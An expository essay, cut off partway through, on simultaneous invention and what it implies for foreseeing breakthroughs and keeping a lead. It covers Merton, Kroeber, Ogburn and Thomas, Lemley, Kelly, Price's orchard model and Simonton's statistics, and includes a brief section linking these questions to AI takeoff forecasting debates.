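# Simultaneous invention: what it shows about foreseeing breakthroughs and keeping a lead

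## What simultaneous invention is and what people infer from it

Simultaneous invention happens when two or more people, working separately, arrive at the same invention at nearly the same time. The telephone is the example most people know. On February 14, 1876, the US Patent Office received a patent application from Alexander Graham Bell, an amateur inventor, and a few hours later a formal notice from Elisha Gray, a professional whose electrical patents went back almost a decade. Both documents described sending speech along a wire by varying the resistance of a circuit. Bell got the patent. Hounshell's *Two Paths to the Telephone* (1981) recounts that Gray dropped the matter on the advice of his lawyer and his financial backer.

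Similar pairs appear throughout the history of science and technology. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each worked out natural selection. Since at least the early nineteenth century, writers have used such cases to argue about how much any single inventor matters. The cases also bear on the more practical questions of whether anyone can foresee a breakthrough and whether whoever makes it stays ahead.

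### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who used the word "multiples" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). A *multiple* is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently, even if years apart. Simultaneous inventions are the multiples that fall close together in time, and how close is a matter of judgment. Bell and Gray were hours apart, but compilers of multiples have also counted Robert Boyle and Edme Mariotte, who reached the law relating the pressure of a gas to its volume fourteen years apart.

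A *singleton* is a discovery or invention that, as far as the record shows, only one person or team ever made. Once news of an invention spreads, other people who could have made it have little reason to try, so some singletons would probably have been multiples if the news hadn't spread. Merton went further in a 1961 paper, quoted in the University of Turku blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and claimed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including the ones that look like singletons. That may be right, but it is hard to test, because a discovery with only one discoverer no longer counts as evidence against it.

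*Independence* means that neither party learned of the other's solution, or of its success, before reaching its own. The definition includes success because a rival who hears only that a thing works still learns that the search is worth the money. Independent inventors may know of each other. Bell, for example, knew about Gray's early experiments with musical tones on a wire and worked faster because of them.

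*Priority* is recognition, by law or by peers, of having been first. For a scientist it mostly means credit, but for an inventor it can mean a patent, which gives the right to exclude others from using the invention. Until 2013 the United States awarded patents to the first person to invent, who was not always the first to apply. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* explains that when two applicants claimed substantially the same thing, the Patent Office opened a *patent interference*, a procedure for deciding which of them had invented it first.

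The *prerequisites* of an invention are the materials, tools and knowledge that must exist before it is possible. The *last missing component* is the part or piece of knowledge whose arrival makes an otherwise ready technology work. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011) imagines that batteries suddenly become much cheaper and last much longer. A number of inventors may then make portable versions of devices that used to need a wall socket. The battery is the last missing component in this example because the inventors already had the ideas, the circuits and presumably the customers.

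### Two arguments from simultaneity

One argument concerns prediction, and "the foresight argument" is a convenient name for it:

1. Rivals reached the same solution at nearly the same time, and did so independently.
2. Independent people rarely converge on one solution by luck, so the solution must have been visible to the field from what it already knew.
3. What several insiders could see, a well-informed observer could also have seen before anyone built it.
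4. Therefore the last missing component of a technology can be foreseen.

The other concerns competition. Call it the no-lead argument:

1. When the first inventor succeeded, rivals were close behind.
2. A rival who is close behind will soon have whatever the first inventor has.
3. An advantage that rivals soon match does not last.
4. Therefore the first inventor had no lasting lead, and the next one should not expect one either.

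People who infer from simultaneous invention that breakthroughs can be foreseen often also infer that a lead is hard to keep, but neither conclusion implies the other. A component could be obvious to everybody for years and still give a monopoly to whoever gets it working. It could also come as a surprise and then spread to every competitor within months.

Lemley comes close to the foresight argument's second premise. He writes that surveys covering hundreds of significant new technologies show two or more teams inventing almost all of them at nearly the same time, and that new ideas are often "in the air". The Library of Congress' *Inventing Telephones at the Centennial* uses the same phrase. It says that Bell, Gray and Thomas Edison all went to the 1876 world's fair in Philadelphia to promote better telegraphs, while the telephone, still a side project, was "in the air as well". The phrase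 can mean that everyone knew what the missing part was, or only that everyone was working on neighbouring problems.

### Where the arguments can break

Whether rivals reached the same solution depends on how narrowly one describes it. Lemley, who regards nearly all important inventions as multiples, also says that Edison's contribution to electric light was a bamboo fibre that worked better as the filament in a lamp Sawyer and Man had developed. Several people invented an electric lamp, but far fewer invented one with that particular filament. The foresight argument requires the narrower description because its conclusion is about a specific component. If rivals achieved the same result with different parts, they shared a goal, but there was no single missing component for them all to see.

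Independence is hard to check, and the people best placed to testify about it have a stake in the answer. Merton's rule of thumb is that a biography that says a scientist cared little about priority will soon describe that scientist fighting over it. Bell and Gray each suspected the other of spying. If one rival did learn from the other, their finishing together shows that news travels, but it is little evidence of what people in the field could see for themselves. A leak doesn't weaken the no-lead argument, because copying still lets a rival catch up.

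Insiders may also see a solution without anyone being able to predict when it will arrive. A shared trigger produces simultaneous inventions whether or not anyone foresaw the trigger. In the battery example, if five firms bring out the same portable device within a year of the cheap battery, that is good evidence that the device was obvious to build once the battery existed. But it isn't evidence that anyone could have predicted three years earlier when the battery would arrive, and it may not even show that the firms knew they were waiting for a battery.

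Hindsight makes breakthroughs look even more foreseeable. Merton points out that we usually know only the scientists who made a simultaneous discovery, and have no idea how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. Suppose ten teams each bet on a different missing component, except for two that make the same bet and are right. People will later know about only those two, so it will look as if the whole field had seen which component was missing, when it was one of nine guesses. An insider can also see a solution without seeing its importance. Gray understood how to build a telephone, but four months before filing he wrote that it had no commercial value at present.

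Both arguments also generalise from cases collected by people who were looking for multiples. Clancy objects that a list of examples shows only that several people *can* have the same idea, because its compilers never counted the ideas that nobody duplicated. This selection is especially a problem for the no-lead argument. An invention gets onto such a list because a rival was close behind, so the list can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

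Even where the gap really was small, it may widen afterwards. Gray was only hours behind Bell but then stopped, and a close rival does not always keep competing. Patent law can also widen the gap. Lemley reports that between 90 and 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits target people who invented the thing independently, so independent inventors who come a close second are not protected from the patent holder. Economists call a benefit that comes from being first and lasts after rivals enter a *first-mover advantage*. It can come from a patent or from customers who find it troublesome to switch. The no-lead argument's second premise assumes that such advantages are weak, or at least that they wear off quickly.

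Whether a rival is keeping up or falling behind also depends on how one measures the gap. The *lead in time* is how long the rival needs to reach what the leader has now. The *lead in ideas* is how many useful findings the leader has that the rival lacks. Suppose a rival stays exactly six months behind. If the field produces ten useful findings a year, the leader has about five that the rival lacks. If the pace rises to a hundred a year, the leader has about fifty, although the lead in time is still six months.

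### The main views

On whether breakthroughs can be foreseen, some people argue that an invention becomes nearly inevitable once its parts exist. Merton agrees, but only under conditions that are "still poorly identified", one of which is that enough competent people are working on the problem. Sceptics answer that many cases listed as simultaneous invention are coincidences, or loosely similar inventions that a compiler has put under one name.

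People disagree about whether pioneers can keep a lead. Some think pioneers gain advantages that last after competitors arrive, while others think pioneers often make mistakes that later entrants learn from. Lemley gives the example of the Wright brothers, whose aeroplane Glenn Curtiss and others soon surpassed.

### Why writers on AI care

Forecasters of AI argue over both questions, usually in terms of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. A takeoff can be fast or slow, depending on how long it lasts, and abrupt or gradual, depending on whether the new abilities arrive in one jump or in many steps. People often confuse the two distinctions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated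 this test at length. It checks whether smaller effects come before larger ones, and a takeoff that passed it would still be very quick by ordinary standards. These writers also use the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough that its holder could dominate everyone else.

Some of them expect an abrupt jump when one missing capability arrives. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a world in which a single key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, with no gradual progress in between. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. The wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence* distinguishes a missing gear, which might be quite a small part, from a "secret sauce", which would have to be a big breakthrough. Anyone who expects such a jump has reason to ask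 whether the last piece can be foreseen. Some also expect whoever gets it first to stay ahead, contrary to the no-lead argument. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published by the research group AI Impacts in 2018, connects the two expectations. It says that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires some large discontinuity, meaning an advance well above what past progress would predict. AI Impacts found no convincing reason to expect one from AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), though it called the question open. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who does expect an abrupt change, objects that an earlier system with nineteen of the twenty critical insights need not have 95 percent of the later system's ability. Elsewhere in his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano says that in an industry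 as large as machine learning or semiconductors, small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work.

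## The view that inventions become inevitable once their parts exist

On this view, an invention will arrive once its prerequisites exist and enough capable people are working on the problem, and it matters little who those people are. Merton counted Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among those who had noticed multiples (the same discovery made independently by different people) and drawn this kind of conclusion. He thought Francis Bacon had some of the main ingredients of the idea about 350 years before Merton wrote. Merton took the fact that different people kept coming up with the theory of multiples as a point in its favour.

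### Kroeber: the supply of able people is constant

In *The Superorganic* (1917), the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argues against writers, including eugenicists, who explained the growth of civilisation by heredity. He starts from the premise that all large populations have about the same proportion of very able people. The Athenians' inherited make-up can hardly have changed between 550 and 450 BC, but their achievements changed enormously. If the supply of ability was constant, the difference must come from what the civilisation already knew and could use. Kroeber says that a hundred Aristotles among cave dwellers would have done less for science than a dozen plodders in the twentieth century.

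This view implies that inventors are replaceable. Kroeber imagines that Wallace dies at sea and that Darwin, with no rival to hurry him, falls fatally ill before publishing. He argues that biologists would still have arrived at natural selection before long, because others were close behind Wallace, as Wallace was close behind Darwin. Kroeber doesn't name any of these others. He infers that they existed because Wallace reached the idea as well as Darwin, which suggests that a third person was close to it but hardly proves it.

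Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity are Kroeber's most dramatic case. Mendel published them in 1865, and biologists ignored them. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each rediscovered them within a few weeks of one another. Kroeber says that without those three, six others would have announced the same laws within another year. He dates the discovery to 1900 "because it could have been discovered only then". Since Mendel discovered the laws in 1865, this is true only if discovering something includes getting other people to notice it. A student of civilisation can fairly care about when people notice a discovery, but that is a different event from somebody finding the answer, and in this case it came 35 years later.

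Kroeber then lists parallel cases. Two men liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877, and four men, all of one nationality, discovered anaesthetics in 1845 and 1846. Two parties also reached the South Pole, which nobody had reached before, in the same summer, though this is an odd example because everyone already knew where the pole was.

Two anthropologists replied in the same year. Edward Sapir, in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*, complained that Kroeber had shrewdly picked his examples from inventions and scientific theories, where such determinism is easiest to defend. Alexander Goldenweiser, whose reply is summarised in Savage Minds' *Responses to the Superorganic* (2013), said that innovators inevitably put something of themselves into whatever they add. Neither objection much weakens the view as applied to technology. Sapir granted "a certain general inevitability" in the growth of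 knowledge and was more worried about how Kroeber's theory treated people like Napoleon. Goldenweiser's point is about the particular form an invention takes, and later defenders of the view concede that point.

### Ogburn and Thomas: 148 cases and two factors

Five years later, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas supported the argument with a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently (*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, 1922). They took the cases from published histories of mechanical invention and of the sciences, from astronomy to psychology, and followed the usual account where the histories disagreed. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 and Harvey's in 1616 seemed too different to count as one discovery. They marked doubtful names with a question mark and some entries still in dispute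 with the words "claimed by". The telescope has nine claimants, but more than half of the entries name only two people.

The dated entries run from 1420, for a disputed claim to printing, to 1901. Most are results in science or mathematics. Only the last thirteen on the list are practical mechanical inventions, such as the sewing machine and the reaper, although electrical devices and scientific instruments appear higher up. Ogburn and Thomas wanted to show that multiples were common, not to count them all, and they said that a longer search would find more.

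Their explanation has two factors, mental ability and the existing stock of culture, meaning tools, materials and knowledge. Ability matters, since inventors come from the upper part of the range in any population. But that range changes very slowly, so it can't explain why an invention appears in one century and not an earlier one. The stock of culture can, because it grows. Ogburn's example is the telegraph. Electricity, coils, batteries and circuits were all familiar, and even the newer parts, the sounding device and the code, had predecessors in the electric bell and the alphabet. The telegraph was mostly a new combination of them. Ogburn also thought that "necessity is the mother of invention" was only half true. People in earlier times needed medicine to stop babies dying at least as urgently as people in 1922 did, but the need didn't produce it.

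Ogburn and Thomas then suggest, with a rhetorical question, that the electric railroad was inevitable once the railroad and the electric motor existed. Their own list supports this about as well as it could. The claims to the electric motor date from 1830 to 1835, and the dated claims to the electric railroad run from 1835 to 1851. So somebody combined the two almost at once, and several others did so again over the next sixteen years.

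But the list has a separate entry for the trolley car, with four inventors dated from 1881 to 1888. The earliest came 46 years after the first claim to an electric railroad. The power supply is a likely reason for the delay. Ogburn and Thomas date the self-exciting dynamo, a generator that could replace expensive batteries, to 1866 and 1867. Someone in 1840 who reasoned from railroads and motors would have correctly predicted the electric railroad, but would probably have missed the dynamo that made it practical.

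Ogburn agreed that one could also make a striking list of things invented only once, but thought it would mean little, since news of an invention keeps others from inventing it again. Merton built a much more ambitious theory on that reply.

### Merton: singletons as interrupted multiples

Earlier writers had treated multiples as surprising. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, said instead that singletons needed a special explanation. On this view, a discovery has only one discoverer because something stopped the others. Merton also had a list of multiples, with 261 cases according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). But no list of multiples, however long, could establish a claim about singletons, so Merton needed other kinds of evidence.

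One kind is lost work that somebody later duplicates. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, left many discoveries unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's point that other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of Cavendish's work. Had Cavendish published, nobody would have needed to repeat the discoveries, and historians would now list them as singletons. This is the best of Merton's evidence because it shows what happens when the first discovery doesn't interfere with later ones.

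Some scientists also give up on a problem when someone gets ahead of them, so the record shows fewer discoverers than there might have been. *Progression of the Inevitable*, a 2009 essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard as saying that he would start on a set of questions, see that several others had taken the same line, and drop it for something else. It is hard to say how many discoverers are missing from the record, because some of those who dropped a problem would never have solved it.

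Merton also argued from how scientists behave when they think a rival is close. They keep early results secret, then rush into print to establish a claim. In a survey of eminent American scientists that Merton cites, rivalry was the most common motive for their work after personal curiosity. In 1828, followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon were already complaining that the thought of a competitor haunted men of science. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, found the same anxiety throughout James Watson's account of the discovery of the structure of DNA, which describes a race for priority against a formidable rival.

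The argument is that scientists know their own fields, and they act as if someone else will soon make the same discovery. This is some evidence, but it supports a weaker claim than Merton's. A scientist who has spent five years on a problem has good reason to hurry even if the chance of being beaten is only one in ten. So many scientists could worry about rivals even if most discoveries would have had no second discoverer for a long time.

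### What is left for genius to do

Merton argues that great scientists matter even if other people would eventually have made all their discoveries, because it would have taken many people to do so. In this account, a genius is "the functional equivalent" of a considerable number of other scientists of varying talent. Merton's evidence is that great scientists took part in a great many multiples. Lord Kelvin, for example, was involved in 30 sets of simultaneous discoveries, according to a count by the psychologist Dean Simonton that *Progression of the Inevitable* reports. Each time, somebody else could do what Kelvin did, but it was often a different person.

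On this view, a genius mostly changes when a discovery is made. Kelly draws on Walter Isaacson's judgement that without Einstein someone else would have discovered relativity, but at least ten years later. That delay is small in the history of physics, but ten years would be a very large lead in an industry where a product lasts five.

Merton also recognized that inevitability depends on how many people work on a problem. He warned that if research funders, worried about "wasteful duplication", supported only one team per problem, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable". Suppose ten teams each have an independent one-in-five chance of solving a problem within a decade. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single team.

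The same numbers make singletons easier to reconcile with Merton's view. The chance that exactly one of the ten teams succeeds is about 27 percent, so a fair number of discoveries that were nearly bound to happen would have a single discoverer by luck alone. The calculation's weakness is that it assumes the teams succeed or fail independently. If all ten learned the same mistaken theory as students, they may all fail together, so having ten teams would not improve the odds much over having one.

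Merton also had an answer to cases like Mendel's, in which a discovery goes unnoticed. Each further person who makes the discovery improves the odds that the field absorbs it, so duplicates protect against neglect as well as failure.

### Lemley on patents and Kelly on convergence

Lemley brought the view into patent law. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* goes through famous inventions and finds several people behind each. For the steamboat, Lemley cites a history that covers eight inventors, including Robert Fulton. Lemley also says more than Kroeber did about why inventors converge. Demand or the price of an input can change for everyone at once, as with the cheap battery. Invention is also usually incremental, so the thirteenth step of a process tends to follow the twelfth, no matter who takes it. Finally, physics allows only some designs to work, and inventors increasingly draw on the same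 published knowledge of physics.

This is awkward for patent law, which is supposed to reward inventions that would not have been obvious to other people in the field. If nearly every important invention has two or more teams close to making it, the Patent Office should arguably grant very few patents. Lemley tentatively defends patents on the grounds that they make inventors race. Inventors who fear that a rival will win and control the technology may finish sooner, even if the invention would have come anyway.

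Lemley relies too heavily on Ogburn and Thomas, however, in saying they found that inventors only rarely have an idea nobody else develops. Their list contains only multiples, so it can't show how rare such ideas are. Lemley's own case histories are better evidence about famous inventions, though they are less informative about ordinary ones.

Kelly's version is the broadest and makes the most concessions. Besides multiples, Kelly cites the prehistory of continents that had little or no contact. Kelly says the current consensus is that people invented agriculture six separate times. The archaeologist John Troeng identified 53 other prehistoric innovations that arose independently in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia), 22 of which also arose in the Americas. Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation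 of 0.93 for the three Old World regions and 0.85 for all four.

These figures are high, but some of the agreement arises simply because some inventions require others. As Kelly acknowledges, nobody can weave before they have thread, or make an axe before they can make a blade. He thinks other regularities, such as pottery always coming before metalwork, have no such explanation, though potters' experience with hot fires seems like a reasonable candidate. The agreement is also about the order of inventions, not their timing. By Kelly's account, West Africans had steel centuries before the Chinese did, and the Chinese had paper money centuries before Europeans. Someone who knew the usual order could have made a decent guess at what would come next, but been wrong by several hundred years about when.

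Kelly's main concession is that only the general form of an invention is inevitable, such as the electric light bulb rather than Edison's particular version of it. Wartime work on nuclear energy illustrates this better, because secrecy kept the teams apart. The historian Spencer Weart studied six teams, one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union and three in the United States. Each independently derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. But the teams wrote it differently and stressed different factors. Four of them mostly treated it as theory. Only two built it into their experiments, and one of those two went on to make a bomb.

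The inventor Danny Hillis gave Kelly a rough picture of how this happens. Tens of thousands of people may think of the same invention. Fewer than one in ten imagines how to do it, one in ten of those works through the practical details, and one in ten of those gets a design to work for long. Starting from 10,000 people, that leaves about ten with a working design, and usually only one of them makes the invention stick. Hillis meant this as a metaphor and the ratios are guesses, but they illustrate a difference that is easy to miss when people call an invention inevitable. Almost everyone can see the general idea, but far fewer people are looking for the last missing component, which is usually something specific, such as a filament or a particular arrangement of parts.

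### What the view says about prediction

None of these writers claims that anyone could have predicted the next invention, let alone its date. Kroeber argues only from discoveries that had already happened. Ogburn and Thomas hold that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but that people can't know them beforehand. Kelly says the final design of the first marketable light bulb "could not have been anticipated by anyone".

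Ogburn had good reason for this caution, because nobody can describe the preconditions fully enough. The aeroplane needed a light and powerful engine, but when Ogburn asked why it came when it did and not ten years earlier, he could answer only that many other things mattered too. The wheel was even harder to explain. Ogburn believed that people had very probably invented it only once, and pointed out that rolling logs and domestic animals were not enough to explain where and when. Ogburn used "chance" to mean the conditions we haven't identified. He also thought it difficult to predict the future course of technology, even in very general terms.

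Twenty-five years later Ogburn was no more confident, even about inventions that already had patents. In a 1947 article, quoted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, he discussed a machine that would receive a newspaper by radio and print it in the home. He could not say whether farmers would buy one. They might, because their papers came late, but a printed paper was cheap, many farms had no electricity, and other inventions might appeal to them more.

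The view does support some forecasts. Once boats and steam engines both worked, somebody was likely to combine them. But, as with the cheap battery, this forecast comes only after the last component exists. Identifying a missing component beforehand requires a full list of prerequisites, which Ogburn found hard to write even for inventions that already existed. The view therefore gives the foresight argument only limited support. Its proponents give good reasons to think that insiders converge, but they mostly do not go on to claim that breakthroughs can be foreseen.

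### What would count against it

Merton's version is also hard to test, since a discovery made by only one person doesn't count against it. In the *London Review of Books*, the historian of science John Hedley Brooke sums up its reasoning as the claim that these "singletons" were "merely forestalled multiples". By that reasoning, if Darwin hadn't made his discovery first, someone else would have.

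The best reply is to look at discoveries that stayed hidden and so could not have forestalled anyone else's. The theory predicts that someone else will make the same discovery within a reasonable time, and that prediction can turn out false. Cavendish's papers are one test, and the theory seems to do well on it. But a historian recognises a discovery in an old notebook largely because later scientists made the same one, and a correct idea that nobody has had since might look like a meaningless scribble. Wartime secrecy gives a cleaner test, since historians can compare what the teams did over the same few years. The four-factor formula fits the prediction, although a Japanese team came close and never quite reached it.

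A second test is whether the parts of a useful device ever existed for centuries without anyone combining them. Native Americans, for instance, made toys with wheels but no carts, so they evidently didn't lack the idea of the wheel. A defender of the view can answer, and may well be right, that they had no animal strong enough to pull a cart worth building. But if defenders can add another missing condition after every delay, no delay can count against the view, which then amounts only to the claim that inventions happen once everything they need is there. Testing the view requires a list of conditions written down before anyone looks at the dates, and nobody in this tradition has supplied one.

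Lemley suggests a third test, probably without meaning to. Merton says that singletons need a special explanation, and Lemley's is that a true singleton often comes from an accident or an error in an experiment, which rivals had no reason to repeat. One could check this against a sample of discoveries. If singletons involved no more accidents than multiples do, that explanation would fail, and Merton's followers would need another.

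In the most systematic recent study, *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier paper in citations, which they treat as a sign that the new papers do the same job. They conclude that breakthroughs emerge as multiples and that Merton's central claim was right. Their method avoids relying on hand-picked examples, but two papers can make the same older paper obsolete in different ways, without making the same discovery.

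## The view that many multiples are chance or loose matches

In Victorian Britain, Galton wrote in *English Men of Science* that "no mere chance would account for simultaneous discovery". He thought that people who made the same discovery without knowing of each other must have drawn on a common, hidden source. Kroeber rejected Galton's ideas about heredity but reasoned about multiples in much the same way.

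Some critics of this reasoning say that chance explains simultaneous discovery rather well if enough people are searching. Others say that many multiples are not really matches, because whoever compiled the list put different inventions under one name.

### Price's orchard

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made the statistical point with a puzzle in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach up and take hold of one of 1,000 apples at random. How many apples will have one hand on them, how many will have several, and how many will have none?

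The average is one hand per apple, but the hands don't spread out evenly. The number on each apple very nearly follows the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many chances to happen and each chance is small. If the mean is μ, the probability that exactly k hands land on a given apple is

P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!

With μ = 1, the probability that no hand reaches for a given apple is about 0.368, and the probability that exactly one does is the same. The probability is about 0.184 for two hands and 0.061 for three. The table compares the resulting numbers of apples with the multiples in Merton's list.

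| People who reach the same thing | Apples, out of 1,000 | Discoveries in Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | nobody can observe these |
| 1 | 368 | not on the list |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

Of the 632 apples that people pick, 264, or about 42 percent, have two or more pickers. Multiples are common even though the pickers didn't coordinate and couldn't see. More than a third of the apples stay on the tree.

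Duplication is even more common when counted by picker. Only 368 of the 1,000 pickers have an apple to themselves. The other 63 percent reach for the same apple as someone else, which would justify the worry about rivals that Merton described.

The numbers in the last two columns are of similar size only because the puzzle has 1,000 apples, so the test is whether the proportions agree. They agree well for two, three and four discoverers, but less well for five or more. Merton's list includes several discoveries with six or more discoverers, while the orchard model predicts fewer than one.

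Luck produces this much overlap only because there are as many pickers as apples. If the same 1,000 people each picked one apple from an orchard of a million, more often than not no two would pick the same one. So chance can explain multiples only if the discoveries within reach at any given time do not vastly outnumber the people looking for them. Kroeber and Ogburn would have agreed, since they thought that existing knowledge limits what anyone can find next.

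In the orchard, the blindfolded people converge on the same apples because apples are scarce, without having seen any of them. This weakens the foresight argument, whose second premise is that independent people rarely converge on a solution by luck, so the field must have been able to see it.

### Simonton's case against inevitability

Simonton took up the orchard analogy in a 1978 paper, which he summarises in *Select Publication Abstracts*. He fitted the Poisson distribution to Merton's list of multiples and to Ogburn and Thomas's. It predicted almost all the variation in how many multiples had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. Simonton concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries are never made, and that scientific and technical progress is therefore largely indeterminate.

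The argument depends on the mean number of discoverers per discovery. If discoveries were nearly inevitable, people would miss very few. Missing only one in a hundred would require a mean of about 4.6, and discoveries would then most often have four or five discoverers. In the actual lists, two is by far the most common number. Simonton calls missed discoveries "nulltons", and in a 1986 paper he put the probability of a nullton at over one third, which corresponds to a fitted mean below about 1.1.

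Nobody can count nulltons, and these lists also leave out singletons. Simonton fitted the curve to discoveries with two or more discoverers and then extended it to cover the other two groups. A quite different process could produce the same observations. For example, the owner of an orchard with 538 apples could make sure that somebody picks every one, and then have 359 blindfolded latecomers each reach for an apple at random. On average, about 276 apples would end up with one picker, 184 with two, 61 with three, 14 with four and two with five. No apple would go unpicked, yet the numbers with two or more pickers would be almost the same as in Price's orchard.

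Research would resemble this second orchard if people kept working on a problem until somebody solved it, and a few others also solved it before they heard about the first solution. *Busses Come in Threes, Why Do Proofs Come in Twos?* (2011), a blog post about pairs of mathematicians who independently proved the same theorem, treats proofs as arriving at random after someone first thinks of the conjecture. If they keep arriving at a steady rate, the chance that nobody has yet found a proof shrinks towards zero over time.

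Simonton's own simulations had this problem. In another 1986 paper, Simonton compared six models, which differed in such things as whether researchers heard about each other's successes and failures. The models predicted similar numbers of multiples with two discoverers, three discoverers and so on, but very different numbers of discoveries that nobody would make. This seriously weakens the claim that people miss over a third of possible discoveries. The good fit supports the idea that chance affects who duplicates whom, but it can't establish how often everyone fails to make a discovery.

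Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, adds that if discoveries were inevitable, multiples with many discoverers should be more common than those with few. But this follows only if people keep looking for things that others have already found, and Merton explains singletons by arguing that people stop looking. Simonton makes much the same point later in the chapter, writing that faster publication "slams the door on further multiples".

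### Where the luck comes from

Simonton uses his chance-combination model to explain why research would involve as much luck as Price's blindfold analogy suggests. In the model, each researcher learns a partial and slightly odd sample of the field's ideas, because people have different teachers, read different books and pick up things from outside the field. Researchers combine these ideas without knowing which combinations will work, discard most of the results and show the rest to colleagues. The combinations that colleagues accept become part of what the next generation learns. Two people whose samples overlap will sometimes arrive at similar combinations, especially if both try many.

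Lord Kelvin took part in many multiples. Merton took such records as evidence that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists. On Simonton's model, people who produce more results have more chances to produce one that somebody else also produces. Both explanations can be true, but Simonton's depends only on the number of results, not on their quality.

In 1979 Simonton compared three explanations for multiples: chance, genius and the *zeitgeist* (the social and intellectual conditions of the time). The data covered 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Two of the four tests examined the number of discoverers per multiple, overall and within each discipline. The other two examined whether eminent scientists take part in more multiples and whether they make the discoveries first. Chance performed best in the tests, followed by the zeitgeist. In a later book, Simonton gives all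 three a role, along with logic, but treats chance as the primary cause.

Simonton also uses accidental discoveries to argue against inevitability in *Creativity in Science*. He lists 23, including X-rays, penicillin and Teflon, and asks how a discovery could be both pure chance and the inevitable product of its time. It could be both if enough people were in a position to make it by accident. An accident with a two percent chance of happening in one laboratory has about an 87 percent chance of happening in at least one of a hundred, if the laboratories are independent.

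Simonton also describes an informal experiment that suggests researchers search less blindly than the model implies. The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon had lunch separately with eight colleagues, all good applied mathematicians. He told each of them about data that followed an exponential curve at large values and a straight line at small ones, and asked for a smooth function to fit the whole range. Within a few minutes, five of them arrived at Max Planck's formula for black-body radiation, which won Planck a Nobel Prize.

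Some of the five may have half-remembered the formula from their own training, but the experiment still suggests that once somebody has stated a problem clearly, people with similar skills may reach the same answer without needing much luck. Brooke notes that simultaneous discovery attracts philosophers because it seems to support the idea that an innovation becomes irresistible once enough data have accumulated. In the experiment, though, Simon had already chosen the data and said what kind of answer he wanted, while Planck's contemporaries had to work out for themselves that this was the problem to solve.

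### Whether news explains the pattern

In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed that communication between scientists, rather than chance, explains how many scientists independently make the same discovery. In the ordinary Poisson model, one discovery has no effect on the chance of another. Brannigan and Wanner found that the historical record was a better fit for a "negative contagious" version, in which each discovery makes a further one less likely because scientists hear about it and stop.

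Simonton replied in 1986 that the improvement was negligible, because the mean and variance of the counts were so nearly equal that the two models made almost the same predictions. The slight contagion in Merton's list, Ogburn and Thomas's list and Simonton's own was in the opposite direction to the one proposed, with each discovery making another slightly *more* likely.

Merton's counts allow a rough check of this. In a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3, the ratio of quadruplets to triplets is μ/4, and so on, so each pair of neighbouring counts gives an estimate of μ. The estimates rise with the number of discoverers, from 0.85 to 1.33 to 1.76, whereas they should fall if news were discouraging later discoverers. The last estimate depends on only six discoveries.

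This pattern doesn't have to mean that one discovery encourages another. Some discoveries may be easier to make than others, and one that three people have already made is probably an easy one, so a fourth person is more likely to make it too. That explanation would give the inevitability view some support. Another possibility is that compilers credited too many people with the same discovery. For example, the nine claimants to the telescope may not all have invented the same device.

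Communication has a clearer effect on timing. According to Simonton, one study found that about a fifth of multiples occurred within a single year, while in more than a third the discoveries were spread over a decade or longer. The average interval between duplicates fell from around 86 years in the sixteenth century to about two in the twentieth. Simonton attributes this drop to news travelling faster. Someone who would have made the discovery much later now reads about it first, so only discoveries made close together become multiples.

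Some of the fall must come from when people compiled the lists. Someone counting multiples in 1980 couldn't include a 1950 discovery that someone else would make again in 2030. More people were also doing research in the twentieth century, which would shorten the intervals even if news travelled no faster.

Still, Simonton's point makes closeness in time much weaker evidence that an invention was due at a particular moment. We see rivals hours or months apart partly because those further behind never got to finish. If Gray had needed another five years, telephones would already have been in use, and there would have been no second independent invention to record.

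### What counts as the same discovery

Price's orchard analogy also assumes that two people can make the same invention. The economist Jacob Schmookler questioned this in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), complaining that lists of multiples group different inventions under one generic name. The sewing machine is a good example. Barthélemy Thimonnier's machine of 1830 made a chain stitch from a single thread, while Elias Howe's of 1846 locked two threads together. The two men count as inventors of the same thing only if it is defined as broadly as "the sewing machine", because Thimonnier's machine didn't make a lockstitch.

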